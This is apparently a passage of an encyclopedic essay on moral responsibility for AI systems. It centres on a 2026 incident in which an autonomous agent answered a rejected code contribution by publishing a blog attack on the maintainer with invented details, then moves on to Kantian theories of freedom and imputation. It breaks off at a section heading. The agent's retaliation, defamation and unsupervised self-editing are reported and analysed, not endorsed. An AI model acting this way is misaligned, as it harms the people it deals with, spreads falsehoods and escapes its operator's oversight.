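# Criteria for moral responsibility in AI systems and whether empirical evidence can settle them

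## What it means to hold an AI system morally responsible

To be morally responsible for an action is to be a proper target of praise or blame for it. Most people consider ordinary adults morally responsible, but not animals or very young children, who can do harm without deserving blame. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be morally responsible. The question has become more practical with the spread of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over hours or days, often through their own internet accounts, without a person approving each step. In February 2026, one such agent published a personal attack on a software developer. The harm was relatively modest, but the victim documented the case unusually well.

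### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine, because the project accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it. The change was a small speed improvement, and the software developer Willison (2026) noted that it addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh later explained that the maintainers set such issues aside for beginners to learn on, and that on reflection they would not have merged this change from anybody.

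The agent replied with a link to an essay of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for evidence that he was a hypocrite. The essay attributed the rejection to insecurity and a fear of being replaced, presented invented details as fact, and called the rejection discrimination. A second post listed lessons learned, including that research into a contributor's history can be used as a weapon. An apology followed, but the essay stayed online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

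Much less is certain about the person behind the agent, whose account nobody has verified. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, someone came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, and switched between models from several companies. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long and often amounted to telling the agent to handle things itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One line of the published statement reads like an admission of having told the agent what to say, but it stands between two denials, so a missing "not" is the likelier explanation. Once complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to act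 more professionally, and then left it running for six days after the attack.

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-text file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It included the words "Your a scientific programming God!", instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and a rule against being an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own personality.

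Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent produced the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. His best evidence for autonomy is the activity record, which shows that the account worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about who had the idea for the attack, since a person could have typed a single instruction in the eighth hour.

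### Causing harm, being liable and being to blame

If the most likely version is true, MJ Rathbun is causally responsible for the attack, because the system's operation produced the essay. Causal responsibility requires nothing more than this, so even a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses two examples to distinguish it from moral responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it.

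The law can hold someone liable whether or not they are morally responsible, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) point out in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if they were not at fault, and under vicarious liability, one party (typically an employer) pays for what another did. A legislature could therefore make the operators of AI agents pay for all the damage their agents do without taking any view on the agents' moral responsibility. In the Matplotlib case, the obstacle was practical. Shambaugh wrote in his first post, also held in the AI Incident Database (2026), that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for its actions, but that nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. Compulsory registration of agents would partly solve this problem, but it would not settle whether MJ Rathbun was morally responsible.

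Being responsible is different from being held responsible. Judging that someone is responsible roughly means crediting them with certain powers and seeing what they did as an exercise of those powers. Holding them responsible means responding accordingly, for instance by blaming them. People sometimes respond this way to things that are not responsible, as when they swear at a printer, so the response does not by itself show that its target is responsible.

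### Three kinds of moral responsibility

Philosophers have come to think that even moral responsibility comes in several kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Responsibility* identifies a 1996 paper by Gary Watson as the turning point. Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker later added answerability as a third kind.

An action is attributable to someone when it expresses what they value or what they are like, so that it reflects on them. Whether the attack is attributable to MJ Rathbun in this sense depends partly on who wrote the agent's soul file. If the operator wrote the line about not standing down, the belligerence seems to be the operator's. If the agent added the line while revising its own file, there is a stronger case for calling the belligerence the agent's own, although the revisions began from a template and a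 trained model that the agent did not choose. Humans do not choose their upbringing either. Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether these agents are only computers playing characters, just as it hardly matters whether a man who breaks into your house is a career criminal or is trying out the lifestyle. That seems right for someone deciding whether to be afraid, but attributability depends on whether the agent has a character or is only playing one, which is still in dispute.

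A person is answerable for an action when it makes sense to ask them why they did it and to weigh their reply. MJ Rathbun seems to meet this standard, since it gave reasons at length, but it is unclear whether those reasons had anything to do with what made it act. The book chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, which builds on Watson's work, argues that holding someone answerable also means considering their capacities at the time they are asked, as well as when they acted, and being ready to listen to the answer. This raises a further difficulty. According to its soul file, MJ Rathbun starts every session afresh, with only its files for memory, and the operator kept changing the underlying model. The system that replies to Shambaugh a week later may share little with the one that wrote the attack beyond a name and a folder of documents.

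Accountability is the kind of responsibility most people have in mind when they talk of blame. On the usual account, members of a moral community owe one another at least minimally decent conduct, and an accountable member who falls short of it is open to blame and perhaps to sanction. The strongest form of accountability involves what philosophers call basic desert. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) uses Derk Pereboom's definition, on which a person deserves blame just because she did the thing while understanding its moral status, regardless of any good that blaming her might do. Gogoshin assumes, without arguing for it, that AI systems cannot be responsible in this way. Many other writers make the same assumption, and the case gives it some support. Shambaugh describes the agent as ephemeral, editable and open to endless duplication, so it is not obvious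 what a penalty would take from it. He asked the operator to shut it down, and the account went quiet. That presumably protected other maintainers, but it did not clearly punish anyone.

Someone can therefore think that the attack reflects badly on MJ Rathbun, that asking it for reasons is of doubtful use, and that blaming it is a mistake. Saying that an AI system is or is not responsible conveys little unless the speaker specifies in which sense.

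### Moral agents, moral patients and ways of escaping blame

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be answerable for it. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. Ordinary adults are both, while a newborn is a patient but not an agent. If Shambaugh's complaint is taken as directed at the system as well as its operator, it treats MJ Rathbun as a moral agent. In its attack, MJ Rathbun called the rejection prejudice, presenting itself as a victim and so as a moral patient. Neither claim establishes the other, so an argument about what people may do to AI systems does not by itself decide what those systems can be blamed for.

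A being can also avoid blame through an excuse or an exemption. An excuse clears a responsible agent of one particular act. The woman at the switch has an excuse because she did not know, but others can still blame her for what she does next. An exemption removes a being, such as the young child, from the class of responsible agents altogether. Defenders of MJ Rathbun could try either. They might offer the excuse that it mistook its invented details about Shambaugh for the truth, but they would then be accepting that it is a responsible agent. Or they might argue that it is exempt because it is a text-producing program, to which blame does not apply.

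The agent's own output supports both sides. It apologized, which makes sense only if it could have been at fault. But in a later comment on GitHub, the site where developers share and review code, it stated that it could only operate within the parameters it had been given. That would be equally true of everything it does, so the comment amounts to a plea for exemption from responsibility. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against giving it much weight, which seems wise. The agent admitted fault and denied that it can be at fault within days, so its statements are not useful evidence on the question.

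### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Aristotle held that a responsible agent must act freely and understand what they are doing. Excuses tend to work by showing that one of these two conditions has failed. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) states them in a form that suits machines: the agent must know the particular facts surrounding the action, and must be able to form a decision freely and select one of a suitable set of alternatives.

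Whether MJ Rathbun met these conditions depends on how demanding we take them to be. It had access to the exchange in which Shambaugh explained why he had closed the request, so in a thin sense the relevant facts were available to it, even though it went on to invent others. On control, the published soul file did not call for an attack on anyone, and the agent could produce courteous text as easily as hostile text. The objection that a computation merely runs its course and selects nothing would also apply to people if prior causes fix every human decision. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think people can be responsible even if their decisions are fixed in this way. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not even require a real alternative. In his example, Jones does something for his own reasons, unaware that Black would have made him do it had he wavered. Jones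 could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute the example, but it shows that a machine cannot be quickly cleared of responsibility on the grounds that it could not have done otherwise.

Matthias is concerned with the responsibility of the people around the machine, which he thinks depends on control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles are not supposed to explode. Learning machines make it harder to assign responsibility this way. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. No user chose this outcome, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the elevator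 had changed its own settings based on experience. Matthias calls such cases, in which nobody has enough control to justly take responsibility, the responsibility gap. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias's paper brought the question of responsibility to learning machines, and later writers often cite it when discussing whether AI systems might themselves be to blame. Matthias did not claim that they are. He states that the responsibility gap concerns the human side of the relationship, and he sets aside whether machines are really intelligent. The machine is not necessarily responsible just because no human is. There may be nobody responsible, as when a remotely steered vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

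The gap may also not have been very wide in the Matplotlib case. A personality file that an agent can rewrite does resemble an elevator that changes its own settings, and the operator may well not have foreseen the essay. But the operator could have asked to see posts before they went up, and could have stopped the agent at any time in the six days that followed. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who failed to warn buyers about the dangers of an adaptive elevator might be responsible for selling it, even if not for the particular delay. By the same reasoning, the operator can be held responsible for letting an unsupervised agent publish under its own name, even if nobody planned the wording of the attack.

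### From facts to a verdict

Arguments for holding an AI system itself responsible mostly share a structure, whatever their details:

Normative premise: a being is morally responsible for what it does if it meets criterion C.

Factual premise: this system meets C.

Verdict: this system is morally responsible for what it does.

The normative premise is a claim about how someone ought to be treated, and the factual premise is a claim about what the system is like. To conclude that the system is not responsible, we need a normative premise with "only if" in place of "if", a change that is easy to overlook. For example, proof that MJ Rathbun felt no malice does not show that it lacks responsibility unless we also assume that a being without feelings can never be responsible.

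Whether an agent is responsible depends heavily on the choice of C. Moritz Schlick, an early twentieth-century philosopher, held that the responsible party is simply whoever reward and punishment can usefully influence. After MJ Rathbun's attack, people criticised it, it posted an apology, the operator told it to be more professional, and it attacked nobody else in this way. One episode proves little about cause and effect, but these are the kind of facts that matter under Schlick's criterion, and on a straightforward reading they make the agent responsible. A bioethicist's opinion piece about the same incident, Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, uses a different criterion. It argues that an agent can simulate regret but cannot truly bear sanction or repair the damage, so a named human being should answer for it. On this view, the apology is irrelevant and the agent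 is not responsible.

The two sides can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about responsibility. If the operator released complete logs and every version of the soul file, they might show that the operator dictated the attack, or that there was never an agent. Either finding would weaken or eliminate the case against MJ Rathbun under almost any criterion. But if the records confirmed Shambaugh's favoured version in every detail, a follower of Schlick and the bioethicist would still disagree about whether MJ Rathbun was responsible, and it is not clear what else in the logs could resolve their disagreement.

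There are four broad positions on moral responsibility. Immanuel Kant held that explaining an action is different from judging it, so even a complete causal explanation does not settle whether the agent is to blame. Others think responsibility depends on capacities that investigators can test for, in particular reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when they change. A third group argues that AI systems cannot be responsible because of the way people make them, however capable they become. The fourth view is that responsibility is a standing people grant one another through resentment, gratitude and similar responses, which P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes.

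Which of these one accepts affects what counts as evidence. Lima and her colleagues ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, who read about bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed humans for the same decisions, though they were less inclined to give the AI systems duties or authority. If responsibility is a standing that people grant, this result bears on whether AI systems are beginning to acquire it. Lima and her colleagues treat the result as a puzzle, since most of the scholars they cite think that blaming a machine is inappropriate however many people do it.

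## Kant's view: explaining an action and judging it are different tasks

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave the best-known reason for thinking that we could know everything that happened and still not know whether anyone is to blame. Like the compatibilists, he held that people are responsible for what they do even though causes determine every human action. But most compatibilists define freedom modestly, for example as acting on one's own desires. Kant meant a much stronger kind of freedom, which he thought no observation could reveal.

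### Empirical and intelligible character

The argument first appears in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, published in 1781 and revised in 1787. It starts from a conflict between causation and freedom. Whatever happens has a cause, and that cause also happened at some time, so it had a cause of its own. Freedom, in Kant's sense, is the power to begin something without being caused to do so by an earlier event. If every event has an earlier cause, there seems to be no room for such freedom.

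Kant's solution depends on a distinction between appearances and things in themselves. Appearances are things as human beings can experience them, arranged in space and time. Things in themselves are those same things as they are apart from the conditions of human experience, though on some readings they are different things. Kant thinks we can know nothing of what they are like. Causal laws hold among appearances without exception, but nothing shows that they also hold for things in themselves. Kant admits that if there were only appearances, freedom would be impossible.

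Kant then applies the distinction to agents. For him, every cause has a character, which is the law by which it operates. A person's empirical character is the pattern observers can learn from her conduct, and her actions follow from it and her circumstances as any natural effect follows from its causes. Her intelligible character, which we can think of but not perceive, is what she is as a thing in itself. It underlies her empirical character and is not in time, so nothing earlier determines it. The same action can therefore be an effect of nature in one respect and of freedom in another.

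Kant says that his scheme does not interfere with physical explanation, and that an investigator should ignore the intelligible character altogether. A psychologist who could not explain some part of a crime would be wrong to cite a free choice as the missing cause, because on Kant's view every part of the crime has a natural cause.

This shows at most that freedom and natural causation do not contradict each other, so Kant still needs a reason to think that anything has an intelligible character. For human beings, he finds it in their non-sensory knowledge of themselves as reasoning creatures, and above all in the word "ought". Nature contains only what is, was or will be, and it makes no more sense to ask what ought to happen in nature than to ask what properties a circle ought to have. Yet people impose rules on their own conduct about what ought to happen, even when it never does. Kant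 says we find no ground for ascribing any such power to lifeless or merely animal nature. This is weaker than saying that animals and machines certainly lack it, which matters when Kantians turn to AI.

### The malicious lie

Kant's example is a malicious lie that has thrown a community into confusion. An investigator can trace it to the liar's poor upbringing, bad company, shameless temperament and thoughtlessness, and to whatever prompted it that day. Kant holds that a person's empirical character determines each act before it takes place, so the investigator may find a full explanation. People still blame the liar, but not for his temperament or his past. They set his past aside and treat the lie as though it began a new series of events, because they think reason could and should have led him to act otherwise, whatever the other causes.

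Kant offers the lie as an illustration and says that examples cannot prove a claim of this kind. The persistence of blame, for instance, does not show that anyone deserves it. The example does illustrate how explaining an action differs from judging it. The investigator wants to know why the lie occurred, while the person who blames wants to know whether the liar had an adequate reason to tell it, which a longer list of causes does not answer.

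In a footnote to the same discussion, Kant adds that the real merit and guilt of actions, even our own, remain hidden from us, and that our judgments can concern only empirical character. Nobody can judge with perfect justice, because nobody can work out how much of an action is due to freedom and how much to a temperament the agent was lucky or unlucky to have. The philosopher Renz finds a related claim in several of Kant's works: we can know our maxims, the principles on which we take ourselves to act, but not whether they moved us on a given occasion. Kant therefore thought that blame was legitimate in general, but that any particular judgment of blame was somewhat uncertain.

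### The turnspit and the eclipse

Kant returned to the problem in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with the example of a thief. If earlier causes made the theft inevitable, it is hard to see how anyone can say that he ought not to have stolen. A popular answer was that the thief is free because he was moved by his own ideas and desires, not by an outside force.

Kant called it a "wretched subterfuge" to count an action as free because its causes are inside the agent. A clock also moves its own hands without anyone pushing them. He argued that it makes no difference whether the causes are internal or external, or whether they are ideas or springs and levers. If they go back to a time before the action, the agent has no power over them when he acts. Leibniz had described a spiritual automaton, a being that ideas drive as matter drives an ordinary machine. Kant replied that such a being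 would have only the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once someone has wound it up. An action without a cause would not be free either, because it would happen by blind chance.

Kant also argued that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and all the outside events that could affect them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free. The calculation would cover only his empirical character, and his freedom, if he has it, belongs to whatever underlies that character.

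Kant thought that conscience supports his view. A man can describe a past wrong as an oversight, or trace it to habits he carelessly let grow, but he still reproaches himself if he knows he was in his senses at the time. A harder case is children who turn vicious early, despite an education that did others good, and whom everyone considers born villains. People blame these children as much as they blame anyone else, and according to Kant the children accept the blame as just. He concludes that their bad conduct flows from principles they freely adopted, which makes them all the more guilty. Many readers today will suspect that blaming them is simply cruel, but the example shows how little Kant lets the causes of people's character excuse what they do.

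Kant holds that the moral law entitles us to assume we are free. A person who recognises that he ought to refuse a bribe has to suppose that he can refuse it, so he infers his freedom from his own awareness of the obligation. Kant does not offer any of this as evidence that freedom exists. He says that we cannot perceive even its possibility, and that we are fortunate if nobody can prove it impossible.

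### Persons, things and degrees of imputation

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant defines a person as a being to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as something to which we can impute nothing. To impute an action to someone is to judge that they are its free author and answer for it. A judge's imputation has legal consequences, while anyone else's is only an assessment. In a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022), Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker first use this definition of a person to examine whether robots could be moral agents.

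Kant measures degrees of imputation by the obstacles the agent faced. Someone who rescues a complete stranger at great sacrifice to himself earns more merit than someone who does an easy favour, because his natural inclinations stood in the way and no strict duty compelled him. A wrongdoer's guilt is greater the easier it was to do the right thing and the weightier the duty. It also matters whether the agent acted in agitation or after cool deliberation.

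These are empirical matters, which may seem odd given that real guilt is supposed to be hidden. Kant can reply that such estimates are the best human judges can manage. But his scale of degrees applies only to a being already counted as a person, so it can't help decide whether MJ Rathbun is one. If MJ Rathbun were a person, its patient search through Shambaugh's past contributions would look like cool deliberation and make its guilt greater. If it is a thing, the search is evidence of how dangerous it is, and there is no guilt to measure.

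### Two worlds or two ways of regarding one world

Kant scholars have never agreed on how to interpret his distinction between appearances and things in themselves. On the older reading, there are two worlds, and a self outside time somehow produces the self we observe. Whether someone is responsible then depends on a fact about this hidden self. This reading has well-known difficulties, since it is unclear how a timeless self could choose anything or reform.

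Henry Allison is the best-known defender of the rival reading, on which there is one world that we can consider in two ways. We can treat an action as an event and ask what caused it, or treat it as a choice and ask what justifies it. Kant's texts support both readings. In the first *Critique*, he describes one and the same event in different aspects, but he also places the intelligible cause outside the series of appearances. In the third part of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that when we think of ourselves as free, we transport ourselves into a "world of understanding". In the same pages, he describes that world as only a standpoint that reason has to adopt to think of itself as practical.

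The *Groundwork* gives another argument, which does not require a second world. Kant says that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. Suppose someone is wondering whether to publish an attack on a colleague. Even if a reliable forecaster told her what she would do, she would still have to decide whether the attack was justified, and in deciding she would have to treat the choice as hers. This is persuasive about people who deliberate, but by itself it proves only that they must regard themselves as free. A sceptic can answer that their freedom may be an unavoidable illusion.

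On the two-world reading of Kant, some fact settles whether an AI system has an intelligible character, though nobody will ever know it. On the one-world reading, we need to ask whether anybody has good reason to regard the system's outputs as choices.

### Korsgaard on holding people responsible

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard has developed the one-world reading furthest in this direction. In her 1992 essay *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, she contrasts two conceptions of responsibility. On the theoretical conception, responsibility is a property that people have or lack, and we try to find out which. On the practical conception, which she favours, to hold someone responsible is to take up an attitude towards him, or better, to enter a relationship with him in which each expects the other to act on reasons that both can share.

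One of her examples is a man who has suffered so much heartbreak that he meets affection with distrust. His friends may reasonably overlook this, but the woman whose love he keeps doubting may reasonably hold it against him, even though she knows just as well how much he has suffered. If responsibility were simply a property of the man, it would be hard to see how both responses could be reasonable.

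A defender of the theoretical conception can answer that the man may be equally responsible in both cases, while the woman has more reason to complain because she is the one he hurts. That explains the example while still treating responsibility as a property of the man. Korsgaard's better argument comes from Kant. If theoretical inquiry can never find freedom, responsibility cannot depend on finding it, and its basis must lie in how people ought to treat one another. We fail to respect an adult if we see him only as a set of causes to manage. Facts about his history and state of mind can still give us reasons to suspend blame, but they are not signs of a hidden metaphysical property. The view resembles Strawson's account of resentment and similar responses, though Korsgaard grounds it in an obligation of respect.

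### Why infancy and madness exempt

Kant plainly exempts infants and the insane from responsibility. This is puzzling, because if no observation can show that someone is free, then presumably none can show that someone is not. *Schizophrenia and Moral Responsibility* (Scholten, 2016) quotes lecture notes in which Kant says that a human being has no power of free choice in earliest childhood, in insanity or in deep sadness, which he considered a kind of insanity. The notes probably predate the first *Critique*, so they are imperfect evidence of his mature view. But in the *Anthropology* of 1798 he still held that an accused person's guilt depends on whether the person had their natural faculties of understanding and judgment at the time, and he called this a wholly psychological question. Kant also thought that madness has its origin in the body.

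Kant seems to hold both that physical causes never remove responsibility and that they sometimes do. The best reply is that we can exempt someone without discovering that she lacks freedom. We can impute only actions, meaning things an agent did on a principle she could grasp and weigh against others. An infant has no such principles yet, and a person in psychosis may have lost the use of hers. We can observe both facts without learning anything about intelligible character.

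Scholten works this out in more detail than Kant did. On his reconstruction, all psychotic symptoms leave patients unable to exchange reasons with other people, but how far patients are exempt from blame depends on their symptoms. Patients with delusions cannot discuss the evidence for what they believe, so they are exempt from responsibility for those beliefs. They remain members of the moral community, however, and escape moral blame only if what they did shows no lack of good will. A man who hits a stranger in the deluded belief that he is defending himself would probably escape blame, but he might not if he used the delusion as an opportunity for cruelty. Patients whose thinking is too disorganised to form intentions or plans are exempt altogether, because they do not meet the conditions for acting at all.

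This seems to be a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. It also explains why Kant kept blaming the born villain, whose understanding works well. The drawback is that empirical tests now decide who is exempt, and freedom only explains why everyone else deserves what they get. A critic may reasonably wonder whether the tests would be enough without freedom.

### Who is inside the practical standpoint

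A more serious difficulty is that, according to Kant, I can find the moral law in my own case but not in yours. Schönecker, in his chapter of the collection, quotes Kant as saying that I can represent another thinking being only by transferring my own self-consciousness to it. Kant says little about when this transfer is justified.

Resemblance to humans is the natural criterion, but it is unclear which resemblances count. MJ Rathbun argued, complained of injustice and apologised in fluent English. In those respects it resembles an adult more closely than a two-year-old does. But it had no body or childhood, and perhaps no experience of any kind. Kant's contemporaries hardly needed to rank these similarities, because everyone who argued with them also had a body and a childhood.

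A follower of Korsgaard can reply that we should not judge responsibility by resemblance. To hold someone responsible is to invite her to give and accept reasons, and to hold you responsible in return. Nobody owes that invitation to a printer, because a printer cannot take it up. But whether a being can take up the invitation is at least partly a fact about that being. If no facts constrained the practical standpoint, a society that refused to regard its slaves as responsible adults would be unkind but not mistaken. A Kantian will surely want to say that the slaveholders were wrong about the people they enslaved. The practical conception therefore cannot avoid theoretical questions entirely, at least when someone is deciding whom to include.

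### Predicting a language model

Kant's perfect predictor was a thought experiment, but something close to it already exists for language models. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, software selects one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. If an engineer makes the software always choose the most likely fragment, or records and reuses the seed of the random number generator, the same model will produce the same text from the same input. Small differences in how chips order their arithmetic can still change the text, but engineers can eliminate most of them. In principle, someone could replay the attack on Shambaugh word for word, but they would need the exact models, files and web pages involved.

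Kant imagined calculating a man's conduct from complete knowledge of his motives. An engineer who replays a model's run can reproduce its output but may have no idea why the model wrote it. Similarly, an astronomer with a copy of the solar system that ran a few days ahead of ours could predict eclipses as certainly as by calculation, but the copy would not explain why they happen.

The difference does not matter much for the verdict, because Kant thought that even a prediction made with full understanding would be compatible with freedom. On his view, the objection that a model merely computes its output therefore fails, since an ideal observer could say the equivalent about the thief. MJ Rathbun later remarked that it could only operate within its parameters. This was probably true, but on Kant's view the remark was no more of a defence than the thief's appeal to the law of causality.

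On Kant's view, some of the facts cited in favor of AI responsibility are as irrelevant as some of those cited against it. An agent may write out pages of reasoning before it acts, and may act on values stored in its own files. These are internal causes that operate through something like ideas, and Kant denied that such causes make a spiritual automaton free. Randomness in the selection of text does not make the agent free either, because chance is not freedom.

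### Kantians on whether AI can be responsible

Most Kantians who have written about AI nevertheless firmly answer no. Schönecker thinks the quickest argument is conclusive. Morality presupposes freedom from natural causes, but the laws of physics determine computers, so computers cannot have practical reason, the capacity to know and will what is good. But the laws of physics also determine human bodies, as Kant insisted. Schönecker acknowledges in a note that Kant reconciles this with freedom by distinguishing the sensible from the intelligible side of a person. The argument therefore works against computers only if they have no intelligible side, and we cannot learn that from physics.

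Benossi and Bernecker argue from the origin of a machine's principles. They suppose for the sake of argument that engineers have built a robot with human-level general intelligence, although their definition of a robot excludes pure software such as MJ Rathbun. They argue that the robot's moral rules would ultimately come from an "alien hand", whether its designers wrote them or it learned them from experience. They then consider a less demanding idea of autonomy, in which an agent need not be the source of the moral law but must be the source of its authority over her. They think a robot would fail this test too, because it could follow rules but could not make them binding on itself.

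Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the machine's purposes. Programmers choose its commands to please users, so other people's happiness determines what it does. Kant called a will heteronomous when something other than its own law determines it. At most, then, such a machine acts in conformity with duty, like the shopkeeper in the *Groundwork* who charges fair prices because it is good for business. This describes a customer-service program quite well, but it is less obviously true of an agent that, if its operator is telling the truth, published an attack nobody had requested or wanted.

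The phrase "alien hand" has an interesting history. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant used it of human beings. He worried that if God had made us and wound us up, we would be thinking automata whose sense of freedom was a delusion. His escape was to say that God creates things in themselves and not their actions in time. Engineers work in time, so they cannot borrow this solution. But parents also work in time, and Kant admitted that we cannot understand how a physical process could produce a free being, while insisting that a child is one. Having been made by someone else therefore cannot be enough to disqualify a machine. Benossi and Bernecker need the further claim that a machine could never make its principles its own, as a person can with the lessons of her upbringing. They assert this more than they show it. (A separate argument, which compares designed agents with victims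 of manipulation, does without Kant's metaphysics.)

Schönecker has another argument, from moral feeling, which he considers more interesting. A perfectly good being would follow the moral law as a matter of course, but human beings experience it as a command. They know through reason what the law requires, and through a feeling of respect that it binds them. A computer that applied Kant's test to a proposed action might get the right answer without knowing that it was under any obligation. Since computers feel nothing, they cannot have practical reason of the human kind. Benossi and Bernecker agree that a human-like robot would need such feelings. However, they reject the more common argument that a lack of emotion rules out moral agency, pointing out that we hold some psychopaths responsible.

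This argument is as much about consciousness as about Kant, and Schönecker does not claim certainty for it. He concedes that if minds evolved from unconscious matter, they might also arise in a computer. He considers this very unlikely because, he argues, a computer is primitive compared with a single living cell, and we have no more reason to credit it with a mind than we do a sewing machine. He wrote before the current generation of language models, and the sewing machine comparison now seems less apt, though greater complexity does not prove feeling. He also holds that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason, and reason is not a natural thing. By that standard, it is hard to see how a person could establish that anyone else feels respect.

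Kant's statements support a more cautious position. If intelligible character is beyond observation, inspecting a system's outputs, code or internal states could neither establish nor refute its freedom. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) starts from Kant's distinction between legality, which concerns outward conduct, and morality, which concerns inner motivation. It concludes that AI systems are unlikely to meet the high threshold for moral agency and considers whether they might count as legal agents instead. Separating the two questions is sensible for legal purposes. But on the cautious reading, even "unlikely" is too strong if it refers to freedom itself, because nobody has evidence from which to estimate the odds.

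The cautious reading treats people and machines differently. Each person has a reason to consider herself free, because she is aware that she ought to do certain things, and she shares a long life with others in which she can come to regard them as free too. With an AI system, we have only its statements. MJ Rathbun's apology used the language of obligation, but we would expect a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce such language whether or not it recognised any obligation. A cautious Kantian will therefore decline to blame MJ Rathbun for the reason Kant gave in the case of lifeless nature, which is that we have found no reason to regard it as free, although nobody has shown that it is not.

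## Who judges the accused: Kant, the physicians and the modern courtroom

A criminal court has to convict or acquit the accused even though nobody can observe freedom, and sometimes it has to decide whether she was mad. In the *Anthropology*, Kant advised judges who were unsure about a defendant's sanity to consult the university's philosophical faculty rather than its medical one. The advice made some sense at the time, because psychology was then part of philosophy. But a few years earlier, doctors and lawyers in Königsberg, where Kant lived, had argued over who was competent to judge a woman accused of killing her baby, and at least one of the doctors took Kant's remark personally.

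### The trial of Margarethe Kaveczynska

Gerlings's *Conflicting minds* (2025) reconstructs the case largely from what the judge and the medical expert published about it. Margarethe Kaveczynska, a Polish noblewoman, had a child outside marriage in 1784, when she was twenty-three. On her mother's instructions, someone put the newborn in a cold room, where it died. Her mother was sentenced to eight years in a correctional facility and Kaveczynska to six. While serving her sentence at the barracks in Pillau, Kaveczynska became pregnant by a corporal. She hid the pregnancy, gave birth in February 1790 and buried the baby in the garden. She maintained that she had seen no sign of life.

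Two surgeons opened the body and put the lungs in cold water. The lungs floated. The surgeons took this as proof that the child had breathed, and concluded that it had suffocated underground. Johann Daniel Metzger, professor of medicine and district physician, was too ill to examine the body, but the surgeons followed his instructions and he endorsed their report. The presiding judge was Theodor Gottlieb von Hippel, the mayor of Königsberg and a former student of Kant's. His court sentenced Kaveczynska to a flogging and forced labour in prison for life.

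On appeal, her lawyer attacked the medical evidence. He argued that the surgeon who found the child should have tried to revive it, and that air blown into the lungs could have made them float. Doctors also disagreed about how reliable the lung test was. Metzger replied that the report mentioned no attempt at revival, so there had been none, and that lawyers had no authority to judge the test. Hippel thought the evidence fell short of certainty and that prison was the more fitting punishment. The appeal court in Berlin nevertheless sentenced Kaveczynska to death by the sword, and King Frederick William II confirmed the sentence.

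The defence did not at first claim that Kaveczynska was insane. Metzger suggested another approach when he remarked that a lawyer with a philosophical mind would have argued from her upbringing, mental capacity, character and circumstances, and left the autopsy alone. In January 1792, after the execution date had been set, a Polish nobleman offered to marry her and travelled to Berlin to plead for her life. The king refused and suggested that the nobleman might be insane. The defence then claimed that Kaveczynska was insane and that she had not understood the judge because her interpreter spoke poor Polish.

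Hippel thought these claims contradicted each other, since someone who cannot reason has no need of an interpreter to help her do it. This argument is weak, because an insane person's words can also be badly translated. He made a better argument when he asked whether doctors had any means of examining a mind besides experience and reason, which everyone has, or whether they knew of bodily signs from which they could infer particular mental illnesses. He was confident that his court could tell reason from insanity without help, and the death sentence stood.

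Metzger had claimed authority over two different questions. The first was whether the child had breathed, which was a question for anatomists, though their test was fallible. The second was whether women who killed their newborns deserved the death penalty. In 1788 he wrote that it was too harsh for them because they were numb in mind at the moment of the act, which he said he had always been able to infer from their confessions. A doctor may well be a good judge of the numbness, but whether the penalty is too harsh also depends on how clear-headed someone must be to deserve death, and medical training does not answer that.

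### Kant against the physicians

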